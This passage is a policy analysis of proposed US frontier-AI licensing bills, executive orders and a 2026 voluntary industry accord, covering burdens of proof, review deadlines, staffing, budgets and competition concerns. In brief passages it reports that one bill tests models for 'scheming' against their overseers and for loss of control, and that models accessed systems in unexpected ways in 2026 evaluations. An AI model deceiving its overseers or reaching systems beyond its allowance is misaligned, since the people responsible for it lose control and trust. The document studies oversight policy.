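Prior approval puts the burden of proof on the developer. This matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it often will be for a new kind of model. If officials see strange behavior in a test and cannot explain it, they can keep the model off the market while they investigate, without having to prove that it would cause a disaster.

This caution harms the developer's customers, including those who would have used the model to defend themselves. Officials have a personal reason to be slow. People will know who approved a model that shuts down a hospital, but probably nobody will find out that a delayed model would have prevented such an attack.

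As a rough illustration, suppose one new model in 20 would cause $10 billion in damage if released immediately, and a review would catch four out of five such models and prevent the damage. The review would then prevent an average of $400 million in damage per model. If each month of delay costs defenders $100 million in attacks they could have stopped with the model, the review is worthwhile only if it takes less than four months. If it catches only half of the dangerous models, the limit falls to two and a half months. If it catches four out of five, and letting vetted defenders use the model during the review halves the cost of delay, the limit rises to eight months.

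All these figures are invented, and nobody has a good estimate of the most important one, the chance that a new model is seriously dangerous. Someone who puts that chance at one in 200 would want a very quick review or none, while someone who thinks one model might do far more than $10 billion in damage would accept a long review. More testing can narrow this disagreement but is unlikely to settle it.

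Delay alone does not reveal unknown dangers. If some bad behaviors appear only after wide release, as Amodei warned, officials may spend six months reading reports about an unused model and understand it no better. They would learn more if a few hundred vetted customers used the model under close monitoring during that time, and defenders would get a head start. The Romney framework's middle tier could have served this purpose if the senators had allowed a temporary license during the evaluation.

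Congress could also set a deadline for licensing decisions, but it would have to say what happens when officials miss it. By law, the FDA has 180 days to act on a new drug application unless the applicant agrees to more time, but a missed deadline does not make the drug legal to sell. An AI licensing law could work the same way, which would preserve prior approval but leave developers waiting. If the law instead allowed release after a missed deadline, a developer could release a model without approval unless the agency blocked it in time.

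The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies this weakness in another plan, which would require the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and developers could release theirs if CAISI missed the evaluation deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would be effective only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

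The first delay could come before any developer applied, because officials would need to write the standards and define their terms, which can take years. The Institute for Security and Technology points to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, officials still had not settled which incidents companies had to report. If a licensing law banned unlicensed releases from its first day, a similar delay would keep every new frontier model off the market, including those that defenders needed. Congress could avoid this by starting the ban only once the standards were ready, but new models would go unreviewed until then. Temporary licenses for vetted customers would be a better interim measure.

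## Release unless the government objects

In April 2024, Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King wanted developers to get a license before releasing a frontier model. In December, they introduced a bill with Senator Hassan that dropped the license. It would only have required a developer to test its model and notify the government, which could then forbid the release.

The sponsors' summary, from the Office of Senator Hassan, promised industry a "presumption of approval". The phrase does not appear in the bill, but it describes the effect fairly well, since a developer would be free to release a model until an official prohibited it. The summary also compared the reviews to those of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that examines foreign purchases of American companies for national security risks.

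### A review that officials could skip

The U.S. Senate bill allowed but did not require the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Safety to open a review after a developer sent in its take-home test results and a written notice. The bill created no certificate or other approval, so a developer that heard nothing back could not have told customers that the government had cleared its model.

After a review, the Under Secretary could have prohibited a model's release if they found that it posed "insufficiently mitigated" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security. The developer would have received an explanation and any technical feedback the Under Secretary thought appropriate.

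Without licensing, officials would have had fewer options. The Romney framework would have let them approve a risky model for vetted customers only, whereas the bill mentioned only a prohibition. If a model was safe enough for security companies but not for the public, the Under Secretary might have had to ban it and wait for the developer to return with a narrower plan. The Secretary of Commerce could "confirm or change" a ban on appeal, which might have included replacing it with limits on access. Officials and the developer would probably have negotiated before any ban.

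Officials would also have had little chance to correct a mistake. A licensing agency can revoke a license later, but under the bill a review could start only after a developer gave notice, and it had to end within 90 days of the Under Secretary accepting the notice. If a researcher discovered in the fifth month that the model could disable hospital networks, the Under Secretary could not have reopened the review unless the developer sent a new notice, perhaps for an updated version.

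### The calendar of a dispute

Contesting a ban could have taken a developer more than nine months. The calendar below assumes that officials use all the time allowed and that the developer files each request immediately.

| Step | Time allowed | Ends on day |
|---|---|---|
| First review | 90 days from acceptance of the notice | 90 |
| Officials notify the developer of a ban | 5 days | 95 |
| Second review, at the developer's request | 90 days | 185 |
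| Officials notify the developer of the result | 5 days | 190 |
| Appeal to the Secretary of Commerce | 90 days | 280 |

That is a long time for a frontier model. In 2026, AISI reported that a model had finished The Last Ones for the first time, and less than eight months later it reported that two newer models had solved the much harder Zero Energy.

The bill did not require a second review before an appeal, so a developer could have appealed directly after the first ban and received an answer by day 185. The process could also have taken longer than 280 days, because that count excludes the time needed to fix the model and any lawsuit after the Secretary's decision. The count also starts when the Under Secretary accepts the notice, and the bill set no deadline for accepting one.

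The effect of a missed deadline would have depended on which deadline officials missed. The Under Secretary could prohibit a model only by notifying the developer within five days of finishing the review, so a late notice would apparently have prevented the ban. The bill set no consequence for a review that took longer than 90 days, and courts often let agencies act after a deadline unless Congress has provided otherwise. Delay after a ban would have hurt the developer, because the model would presumably have stayed off the market until officials finished the second review or the appeal.

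### A penalty that silence could avoid

Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could have gone to prison for up to ten years. The Under Secretary would have had to fine anyone who broke any provision of the bill up to $1 million a day, or at most $365 million a year. The bill set no minimum fine, so a lenient official could have imposed a trivial one. The Attorney General could also have asked a federal court to enforce the bill.

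The prison term applied only to a model that the Under Secretary had prohibited, and the Under Secretary could review a model only after receiving a notice. A developer that released its model without sending a notice would therefore have risked a fine but not prison. This gave companies some reason to skip the notice if they expected a ban, but not if they expected to pass.

If a company released its model without giving notice, a court order might have stopped it from continuing to sell access. But the sponsors could have removed the temptation to skip the notice by letting the Under Secretary open a review without one, or by making it a crime to knowingly release a covered model without giving notice.

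### Releasing a model during its review

The bill prohibited the release of a model that the Under Secretary had already banned, but it did not require a developer to wait for officials to decide. A developer could have released a model the day after sending its notice, whereas companies planning a large merger must wait after notifying the government.

The sponsors probably didn't intend this. The bill refers to "pre-deployment" reviews of models that someone is "seeking to deploy", and the sponsors' summary mentions a 90-day window for review. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* reported that developers would have to provide that window. But in the bill itself, the 90 days are a deadline for officials. A court might have been reluctant to infer a waiting period that Congress had not written, especially when the fines were so large.

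The Secretary of Commerce could have fixed the problem, because the bill allowed regulations setting timelines for tests and notices. A rule requiring notice 95 days before release would have left enough time for a full review and the five-day notification. But the Secretary did not have to issue one, and a later Secretary could have repealed it. If the waiting period began only when the Under Secretary accepted the notice, a slow official could have kept a model off the market indefinitely, much as under prior approval.

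The gap would have been tolerable for a model that stays on its developer's servers. If a ban came on day 95, the developer could have cut off access, limiting the harm to what people had done with the model in about three months.

For an open-weight model, a ban on day 95 would have come too late. Thousands of people might already have had the weights, and the developer would have broken no rule by publishing them during the review. The ban would have stopped the developer from distributing more copies, but it might not have stopped anyone else, because the bill defined "deploy" as something a developer does. A website that only passed on the files would not have counted as a developer, though someone who fine-tuned the model would have.

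The comparison with CFIUS fails here because nobody can reverse the release of a model's weights the way the government can reverse a foreign purchase. The US president can order a foreign buyer to give up an American company even after buying it, and in 2019 CFIUS pressed the Chinese owner of the dating app Grindr to sell it, about three years after that owner had bought a majority stake.

A mandatory waiting period only for open weights would have closed the most dangerous part of the gap with only a modest burden. A developer could have sold access to the model from the first day and published the weights after the review. Officials would also have learned from three months of real use. The rule would have been harder on developers that publish weights but have no servers to offer the model themselves.

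### Compulsory testing in the 2025 bill

Hawley and Blumenthal had put licensing first in their 2023 outline, but the bill they introduced on September 29, 2025, would require only testing. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would have the Department of Energy set up a testing program within 90 days of enactment. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and give the department whatever it needed, which might include source code, training data and model weights. Anyone who released a system without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit, whereas the 2024 bill had set that amount as the maximum.

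The department's tests would cover much more than the 2024 bill's five risks. They would collect data on the likelihood of weaponization, threats to critical infrastructure, "scheming" (an AI system deceiving the people in charge of it) and loss of control. The definition of loss of control is broad enough to include a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction". A chatbot that writes 300 words when asked for 200 would fit it, so the department would have to decide which failures deserved attention.

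The bill sets no pass mark, so a system could do badly in all these tests and still legally be sold. Developers would receive a formal report on the risks, and the department would recommend ways to contain them. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommended "licensing requirements". The program would thus gather evidence for a future licensing law, and it would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

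According to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, developers would have to submit their systems for testing before release. The bill does require them to participate, but it does not define participation or set a deadline for the tests. If the department asked for nothing and tested nothing, a developer willing to participate could probably release its system. The department could also delay a release for months by repeatedly asking for more material, without ever finding the system dangerous. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) similarly argues that the bill gives the department no formal regulatory oversight but creates a "de facto regulatory scheme" through its information demands and penalties.

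Transferring model weights would also create a security problem, because thieves could target the second copy. The Department of Energy would be a better custodian than most agencies because it has long experience guarding nuclear secrets. It could reduce the risk further by testing models on the developers' own servers where possible.

### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, describes the House bill of July 23, 2026, as a national, risk-based framework. Most of the bill's duties concern disclosure and outside assessment, which Obernolte emphasized in a statement to Ripon Advance. But the bill also includes a power to stop a model, and that power is in some ways stronger than the one in the 2024 bill.

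Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a developer would publish a safety report before or when it releases a new model. Large developers would also have to file a yearly statement identifying themselves and their owners. This yearly filing is registration, because large developers could not lawfully operate without it but would not have to wait for approval.

Under the act, the largest developers would each hire a licensed outside assessor, who would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safety measures were adequate. The act defines adequate measures as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer would have 14 days to respond in writing to recommended fixes, and the assessor would have a week to judge the response. The act would penalize a developer for failing to respond but sets no separate penalty for rejecting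 the advice. An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The Secretary could issue an emergency order with or without a referral. The order could stop a model's development, release or use inside the company at any point in the model's life. It could also restrict only certain users, purposes or means of access. For example, the Secretary could let a company keep selling online access to a model but forbid it to publish the weights. This would restore some of the flexibility of the Romney framework's tiers, but only in an emergency.

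An order would work like this:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary finding and normally gives the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem, but can skip this step if the danger is too close.
2. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days.
3. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request.
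4. The Secretary can issue a final order lasting 90 days and renew it with fresh findings.

Until the Secretary issued a final order, the developer could challenge a provisional one in court only on constitutional grounds. Violating an order could bring a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and willful violators could also face a criminal fine and up to ten years in prison.

Unlike the 2024 bill, the FRONTIER Act would stop the model before the dispute is heard. It also sets a much higher standard for stopping it. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. For an emergency order, the risk must also be "present or impending". If a model helped criminals carry out 200 unrelated break-ins that each cost $10 million, the $2 billion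 total might not count, because no single incident came near $1 billion.

The act deals better with copies than the 2024 bill did. An order would normally cover fine-tuned versions of the model and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs, which would include many distilled copies. The order would bind the developer and anyone who knowingly acted with the developer. Someone acting independently who had already downloaded the weights would still be free to use them. Since developers could publish their reports at the moment of release, the Secretary might not learn of an open-weight model until it was too late to stop it.

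The July text also makes emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Developers would know which rules applied, but the government might lose other powers to act on such risks. Hashim (2026) made a related complaint in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* about a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had circulated. Hashim argued that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it already was to keep a dangerous model off the market.

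Representative Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, later revised the FRONTIER Act. According to Hashim and colleagues, her version keeps the outside assessors and the government's power to block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards. It also leaves stronger state laws in place, whereas the July text would have stopped states from imposing their own transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers.

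### Government testers in the SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act comes closer to licensing. Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-CA), Don Beyer (D-VA) and Celeste Maloy (R-UT) published an outline on November 19, 2026, and a discussion draft followed. Hashim and colleagues report that the act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

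The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use these powers to prohibit fully automated AI research. CAISI could limit the pace of development long before there was a finished model to license.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes civil penalties for companies and "targeted emergency authority" for the government over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Maloy said companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their systems are widely used. That principle puts the burden on the developer, as a license does, but the Secretary's power to block a release puts at least part of it back on the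 government.

If a developer had to wait for the evaluators to finish, a slow evaluation could delay a model as much as a slow licensing office could. Otherwise, the Secretary would mainly use the tests to decide when to step in. The government could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. Until then, the government could stop a dangerous model but would lack the new inspectors meant to find one.

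The four bills compare as follows, using the July text of the FRONTIER Act:

| Bill | What triggers government action | Standard | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Romney bill | The developer's notice, after which a review is optional | Insufficiently mitigated risk to national security in five areas | The developer may release the model |
| 2025 Risk Evaluation Act | Development of a system above 10^26 operations | Participation in testing, with no required result | A cooperative developer can probably release it |
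| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary's finding of danger, with or without a referral | Present or impending catastrophic risk | The developer may release the model after publishing its report |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Tests by government evaluators, or an emergency | Government safety standards, or serious and immediate danger | The developer must still meet the standards once they take effect |

### Who has to prove what

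Prior approval puts the burden of proof on the developer, while a power to block makes officials find a reason to stop the model.

Suppose a dangerous model would cause $10 billion in damage, and banning a harmless one would cost society $500 million in lost benefits. A ban is then worthwhile on average if the model has more than about a 5% chance of being dangerous. If the law made officials prove that a disaster was more likely than not, they would have to allow a model with a 40% chance of causing one. On average, releasing that model would cost $4 billion, while banning it would cost $300 million.

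These numbers are invented, but they show that a power to block need not be weak. The wording of the standard matters as much as who bears the burden of proof. The 2024 bill required a finding of insufficiently mitigated risk, and a 5% chance of a huge loss might have met that standard. The FRONTIER Act requires a present or impending danger, which would be much harder to show.

The burden of proof also affects how hard developers look for problems. When a model is approved unless officials object, a company gains little from running an extra test that might give them a reason to object. An applicant for a license has more reason to run the test, because missing evidence could lead to a refusal. The 2024 bill reduced this difference by making developers use the government's test, and the SAFE AI Act would go further by putting government testers in charge.

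A power to block has a clear advantage over prior approval in workload. Suppose developers submit 60 models in a year and the office can thoroughly review 40. Under prior approval, the other 20 have to wait, even if most are minor variations on models already in use. Under a power to block, the office can let those 20 go without review and concentrate on the riskiest. If three of the 60 are dangerous and the office chooses which to review at random, it will miss one on average. If the developers' own tests are good enough to place all three among the 40, the office can catch them without delaying the rest. It is therefore especially important that developers test honestly, since a falsely reassuring score could keep a dangerous model from being reviewed.

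Officials' incentives would change too. Licensing officials have a reason to delay, so they are likely to keep too many safe models waiting. Under the 2024 bill, the easiest course would have been to let the 90 days run out, because to stop a model the Under Secretary would have had to issue a written explanation and defend it against a wealthy company. An office with only a power to block is therefore likely to let too many dangerous models through.

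For models that stay on their developers' servers, a power to block release seems better than required approval if it comes with a waiting period and lets officials act on new evidence after release. Mistakes would still do damage, but the government could stop the model. Open weights justify putting the burden on the developer, because officials cannot correct a mistaken release. Congress could combine the two approaches by allowing the release of hosted models unless officials object within 95 days, while requiring approval before anyone publishes the weights of a model above the threshold. The MONITOR Act would instead require approval for every advanced model.

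## Who would run the regime, and what the executive branch does without one

Under any of the proposed laws, a few officials would have had weeks or months to judge a model that a large company had spent much longer building. The proposals differed on where those officials should work, and Congress has not chosen. Since 2023, two administrations have made their own arrangements with AI companies.

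### A new agency or an old one

Altman and Microsoft both wanted a new agency. Microsoft argued in its white paper that existing regulators could keep policing AI applications, but that highly capable models and the data centers that run them would need new rules, which a new agency could best carry out.

Blumenthal and Hawley wanted an independent body. In the US government, that usually means a commission whose members the president cannot fire over policy disagreements. The senators did not say whether they wanted a commission, and such protection may do little to prevent firings. In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), although the law allowed their removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

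The framework's conflict-of-interest rules might have stopped an official from owning shares in an AI company or taking a job at one soon after reviewing its model. They would also have made hiring harder, because many of the engineers who understand frontier models work for a handful of companies and own stock in them. Enforcement by state attorneys general would have been a backup if the federal body was slow or under political pressure, but different states might have interpreted the same rule differently for the same company.

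Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King left the choice of who would run the regime to Congress. The text archived by AGORA gives four options, each with a short justification. The last column below is not from the senators.

| Option | The senators' reason | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Interagency body modeled on CFIUS | Uses each agency's expertise and keeps the agencies coordinated | Agencies with different missions have to agree |
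| Department of Commerce | Already has NIST for standards and the Bureau of Industry and Security for export controls | Also has the job of promoting American business |
| Department of Energy | Knows high-performance computing, oversees the national laboratories and handles classified information | Has little experience of regulating commercial software |
| New agency | Frontier models pose new risks that no existing agency's remit fits | Takes years to build |

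CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments, is an awkward model for quick decisions about AI. The Treasury Department chairs it, several other departments take part in its decisions, and only the president can forbid a deal outright. An AI committee built the same way would send its hardest cases to the president.

Whichever option Congress picked, the senators wanted the office staffed with skilled AI scientists and engineers, along with specialists in biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear security whom other agencies could lend. The security specialists already worked for the government, but most of the AI scientists and engineers did not, and putting the office in a different department would not have changed that.

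### The office in the 2024 bill

The bill that followed in December 2024 combined two of the options. It would have put an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department and required it to work with eight agencies. According to the U.S. Senate text, these were the Departments of Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, the Bureau of Industry and Security, NIST, the National Nuclear Security Administration, CISA and the NSA. Each would have had to lend the office at least one employee for at least a year, so the office was guaranteed only eight borrowed employees.

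The president would have appointed an Under Secretary to run the office, with the Senate's consent. The Under Secretary would have needed experience in national security but not in AI. The staff would have had to include experts in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics. Chemistry was not on the list, although chemical threats were among the five risks the office would have had to review. The Under Secretary could have added chemistry.

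During a review, the Under Secretary would have consulted the other agencies only as the Under Secretary thought appropriate. None of them would have had a veto, so the office could have approved a model with strong hacking skills over the NSA's objections. This would have been faster than requiring a committee to agree, but the office might have ignored the people who knew most.

The office would not have been independent. The bill gave the Under Secretary no protection from being fired, and the Secretary of Commerce would have decided appeals, so a company that lost on the evidence could have asked the White House to intervene.

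The office could have hired, paid and fired up to 50 employees outside the usual civil-service rules. In 2024 the standard federal pay scale stopped at about $192,000 a year, while leading AI companies often paid experienced researchers several times that. The exemption would have let the office pay more and hire faster. It would also have made these employees easier to fire, perhaps for giving an unwelcome opinion about a powerful company's model.

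Commerce had 180 days to open the office, but the test, the red-teaming standards, the customer-checking rules for sellers of chips and cloud computing, and the regulations for reviews were all due within a year of the bill becoming law. If Commerce had used all 180 days, the new staff would have had about six months to write them all, possibly before the Senate had confirmed the head of the office.

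### What $50 million buys

The bill authorized $50 million for the office, but Congress would have had to provide the money in a separate law and could have provided less. The bill did not specify that the amount was annual, so the office might have had to make it last more than one year.

If it did receive $50 million every year and each employee cost $250,000, including benefits and overhead, a staff of 120 would cost $30 million, leaving $20 million for computing, secure offices and contractors. If half the staff reviewed 30 models a year, each model would get two person-years of work, or eight people for three months. With 60 models, each would get four people for three months.

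Eight people could probably review a developer's test results within 90 days, because the developer would already have paid for the testing. They would struggle to repeat the tests themselves on every model. The other half of the staff would have had to update the standards, inspect security reports, keep track of data centers and defend the office's decisions in court.

In 2023 the British government gave £100 million, then about $125 million, to the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, which tests models but has no power to license or block them. Congress gave the US AI Safety Institute much less, up to $10 million for 2024. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the agency Senator Graham had in mind when he proposed AI licenses, has roughly 2,800 employees and a budget of close to $1 billion a year. It inspects reactors across the country, so an AI office would not need to be nearly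 as large.

$50 million a year would therefore have been a reasonable start for an office that mainly read developers' results, but too little for one that tested every frontier model independently. A single payment of $50 million would have been too little for either.

Congress could have closed the gap with fees. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates. A fee of $1 million for each of 40 reviews would raise $40 million a year, and the fee would be small for a company that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. But fees make a regulator depend on the industry for money, so Congress should set them by law rather than let the office negotiate them.

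### Promises and reports, 2023 to 2025

On July 21, 2023, two months after Altman's testimony, the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to have their own staff and outside experts test models before release, share information about risks with governments and each other, and protect unreleased weights from theft. The testing promise covered only models more powerful than those already on the market. No official was assigned to check whether the companies complied. However, the FTC can act against deceptive business practices, which might include publicly promising a safety test and then skipping it.

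President Biden went further on October 30, 2023, with Executive Order 14110. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training, or planning to train, models above the compute threshold. Under this registration requirement, companies had to describe their training activities, who held the weights, how the weights were protected, and their red-teaming results, but they did not need a license.

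The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defense. Willfully ignoring such a demand can bring up to a year in prison. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule requiring the reports every quarter, but never finalized it. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. A statute would have been much harder to undo, because repealing one takes an act of Congress.

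The AI Safety Institute, which Commerce had set up inside NIST, lasted longer. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. That fall, it and its British counterpart tested models from both companies. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI kept the voluntary agreements and the tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. Its new tasks included evaluating foreign AI systems and opposing foreign rules that the administration considered burdensome to American companies.

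CAISI may since have changed its name again. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), Trump signed an order on September 29, 2026, requiring agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Two weeks later, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) named the "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence" as a partner. This is presumably the same body as CAISI, since the initials are nearly identical.

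### The executive order of June 2026

By spring 2026 the Trump administration wanted to see powerful models before their public release. On May 21 Trump refused to sign a draft order that would have given the government 90 days to review a new model. PBS reported that he told reporters he did not want to "get in the way" of America's lead over China. The review would probably have been voluntary, as PBS and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described it. The Next Web called it mandatory, but a mandatory review would have needed a legal basis that no AI statute supplied.

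Trump signed a shorter version on June 2 as Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The law firm summary Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* and the order's text describe a process that works roughly like this:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark for measuring the advanced cyber abilities of AI models.
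2. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", after consulting the White House's cyber and science advisers and the head of CISA.
3. A developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, who get the model early.

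The order thus uses a capability threshold, which Altman and Microsoft had preferred in 2023. Officials can raise or lower it without going to Congress. Because the benchmark is classified, developers will find it harder to train a model to score just below the threshold, but outside experts can't check whether the threshold is sensible. The benchmark also measures only cyber abilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but very good at helping someone make a biological weapon would not qualify.

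The trusted-partner stage could give defenders the head start that the Romney framework's middle tier might have provided. The 30 days come before this stage, so more than a month could pass between the government's first look at a model and its public release.

Agencies had until August 1 to design the process, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. In August, an official said the framework was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Many of its details remained confidential (Tucker, 2026, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*).

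The order does not let officials block a model's release. Taft quotes a clause that bars anyone from reading the section as authorizing "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement. A developer can decline to take part, or hand over its model and release it after 30 days even if the testers object.

This seems to conflict with the claim by Hashim and colleagues that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the administration's current approach, unless they are describing what happens in practice. If the leading developers all submit their models, wait for the testers to finish and hold back any model that officials object to, the result for them is close to prior approval. The confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to know how often officials have objected or whether a company has ever released a model despite an objection. The MONITOR Act would still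 change the law by requiring what the administration now requests.

### The accord and its December deadline

The administration's second arrangement concerns how companies control their models, including unreleased ones. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord. Microsoft, which had asked for licensing in 2023, did not sign it.

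The accord has four layers: technical controls, an internal team to monitor them, an independent audit and oversight by the company board. The signatories left room for later legislation and called the accord "morally binding", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized part of the terms as "police yourselves".

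Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). It adopted a charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It is a group of senior officials with other jobs, unlike the specialist office that the 2024 bill would have created.

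The accord originally had no deadlines. The task force and the six companies agreed on some at a December 3 meeting, and Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

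A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, because there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The December deadline also falls a month before the company must have standards to audit against. The standards are internal, so each company apparently writes its own. Financial auditors have an easier task, since they check a company's accounts against rules the company did not write.

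The accord does address a danger that the 2024 bill largely missed. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Models accessed systems in unexpected ways during the security evaluations of summer 2026.

Two weeks before the signing, the coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation warned the Senate that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". It complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. An auditor might help with this, but under the published deadlines a company does not have to show the audit to the public or Congress.

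### The price of refusing

The arrangements since 2023 compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Legal basis | What a company does | Legal penalty for declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments of July 2023 | None | Tests models and protects weights | None |
| Order 14110 (revoked) | Defense Production Act | Reports on training, security and test results | A fine or prison for willful refusal |
| CAISI agreements | Voluntary agreement | Gives testers access to models | None |
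| Order 14409 | The president's authority over federal agencies | Gives officials up to 30 days' access | None |
| Accord of September 2026 | None | Sets controls, hires an auditor, involves its board | None |

Only the revoked order could compel a company to do anything. The FTC can act against deceptive claims, so a company that joins a voluntary scheme takes on slightly more legal risk than one that stays out.

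The practical risks of refusing may be larger. The federal government buys AI services, controls exports of advanced chips and influences how quickly companies can build data centers. Trump also backed a rapid expansion of data centers when he signed the accord, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A company that depends on those data centers has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the White House, even if nobody threatens it.

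Informal pressure can be worse for a company than a licensing law. A developer can challenge a refused license in court, but if an official quietly asks for another month of testing, there may be no decision to challenge. A company might comply with an unreasonable request while a rival with better connections releases a similar model on time.

A company willing to accept the political consequences could release a dangerous model, and the government would have to look for authority in laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. Hashim suggested in October that some means of stopping a release already exist. Export control law is one candidate. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a license to send abroad the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind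 the rule. Such a rule could hinder a company that hosts its models in foreign data centers, but it would not stop the company from offering a model to Americans from US servers. The 2025 rule also exempted published weights.

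## The dispute over licensing itself

Critics think licensing would do more harm than good, even if it would be easier to challenge in court than informal White House pressure. They argue that it would protect the biggest companies, could not contain dangerous capabilities for long, would end open-weight releases of frontier models, and would violate the First Amendment.

### Who gains from a license

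Altman's proposal drew accusations of self-interest within a day. Alex Ratner, chief executive of Snorkel AI, agreed that AI risks were serious but called the argument for licensing "self-serving", according to BigDATAwire's *Altman’s Suggestion for AI Licenses Draws Mixed Response* (2023). He said licensing would reserve AI for a chosen few and destroy the academic and open-source work that had made the technology possible. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* also warned that licenses could cement the dominance of OpenAI and Google, and suggested waiting a year or two before passing a major law.

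The argument that licensing would favor large companies rests on two premises. The first is that a review costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, so it burdens the small one more. The second is that large companies have more contact with the officials who write the standards and can press for rules that suit them.

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), a law review article by lawyers and computer scientists, most of them at Stanford, gives some support to the concerns that licensing limits competition and that industry groups can influence it. The article cites a study that put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $1.141 billion, though that figure overstates the cost of approval because it includes the research needed to develop the drug. It cites another study that found new high-risk medical devices faced meaningful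 competition only from established companies. On influence, it cites research linking lobbying by doctors' groups to a higher chance that a state will license health care jobs.

The best reply is that very few start-ups would need a license. Senator Reed's office said the Romney framework's safeguards would apply "to only the very largest and most advanced models", which fits the senators' stated concern for small companies. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak would take about 69 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. At $2 an hour, a training run of that size would cost roughly $140 million. If the review cost another $5 million, the total would rise by less than 4%.

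Delay would probably hurt start-ups more than the cost of testing. A company with many products can wait three months for a decision, but a start-up with one finished model and no income may run out of money. A threshold fixed at 10^26 training operations would also cover smaller companies as computing gets cheaper.

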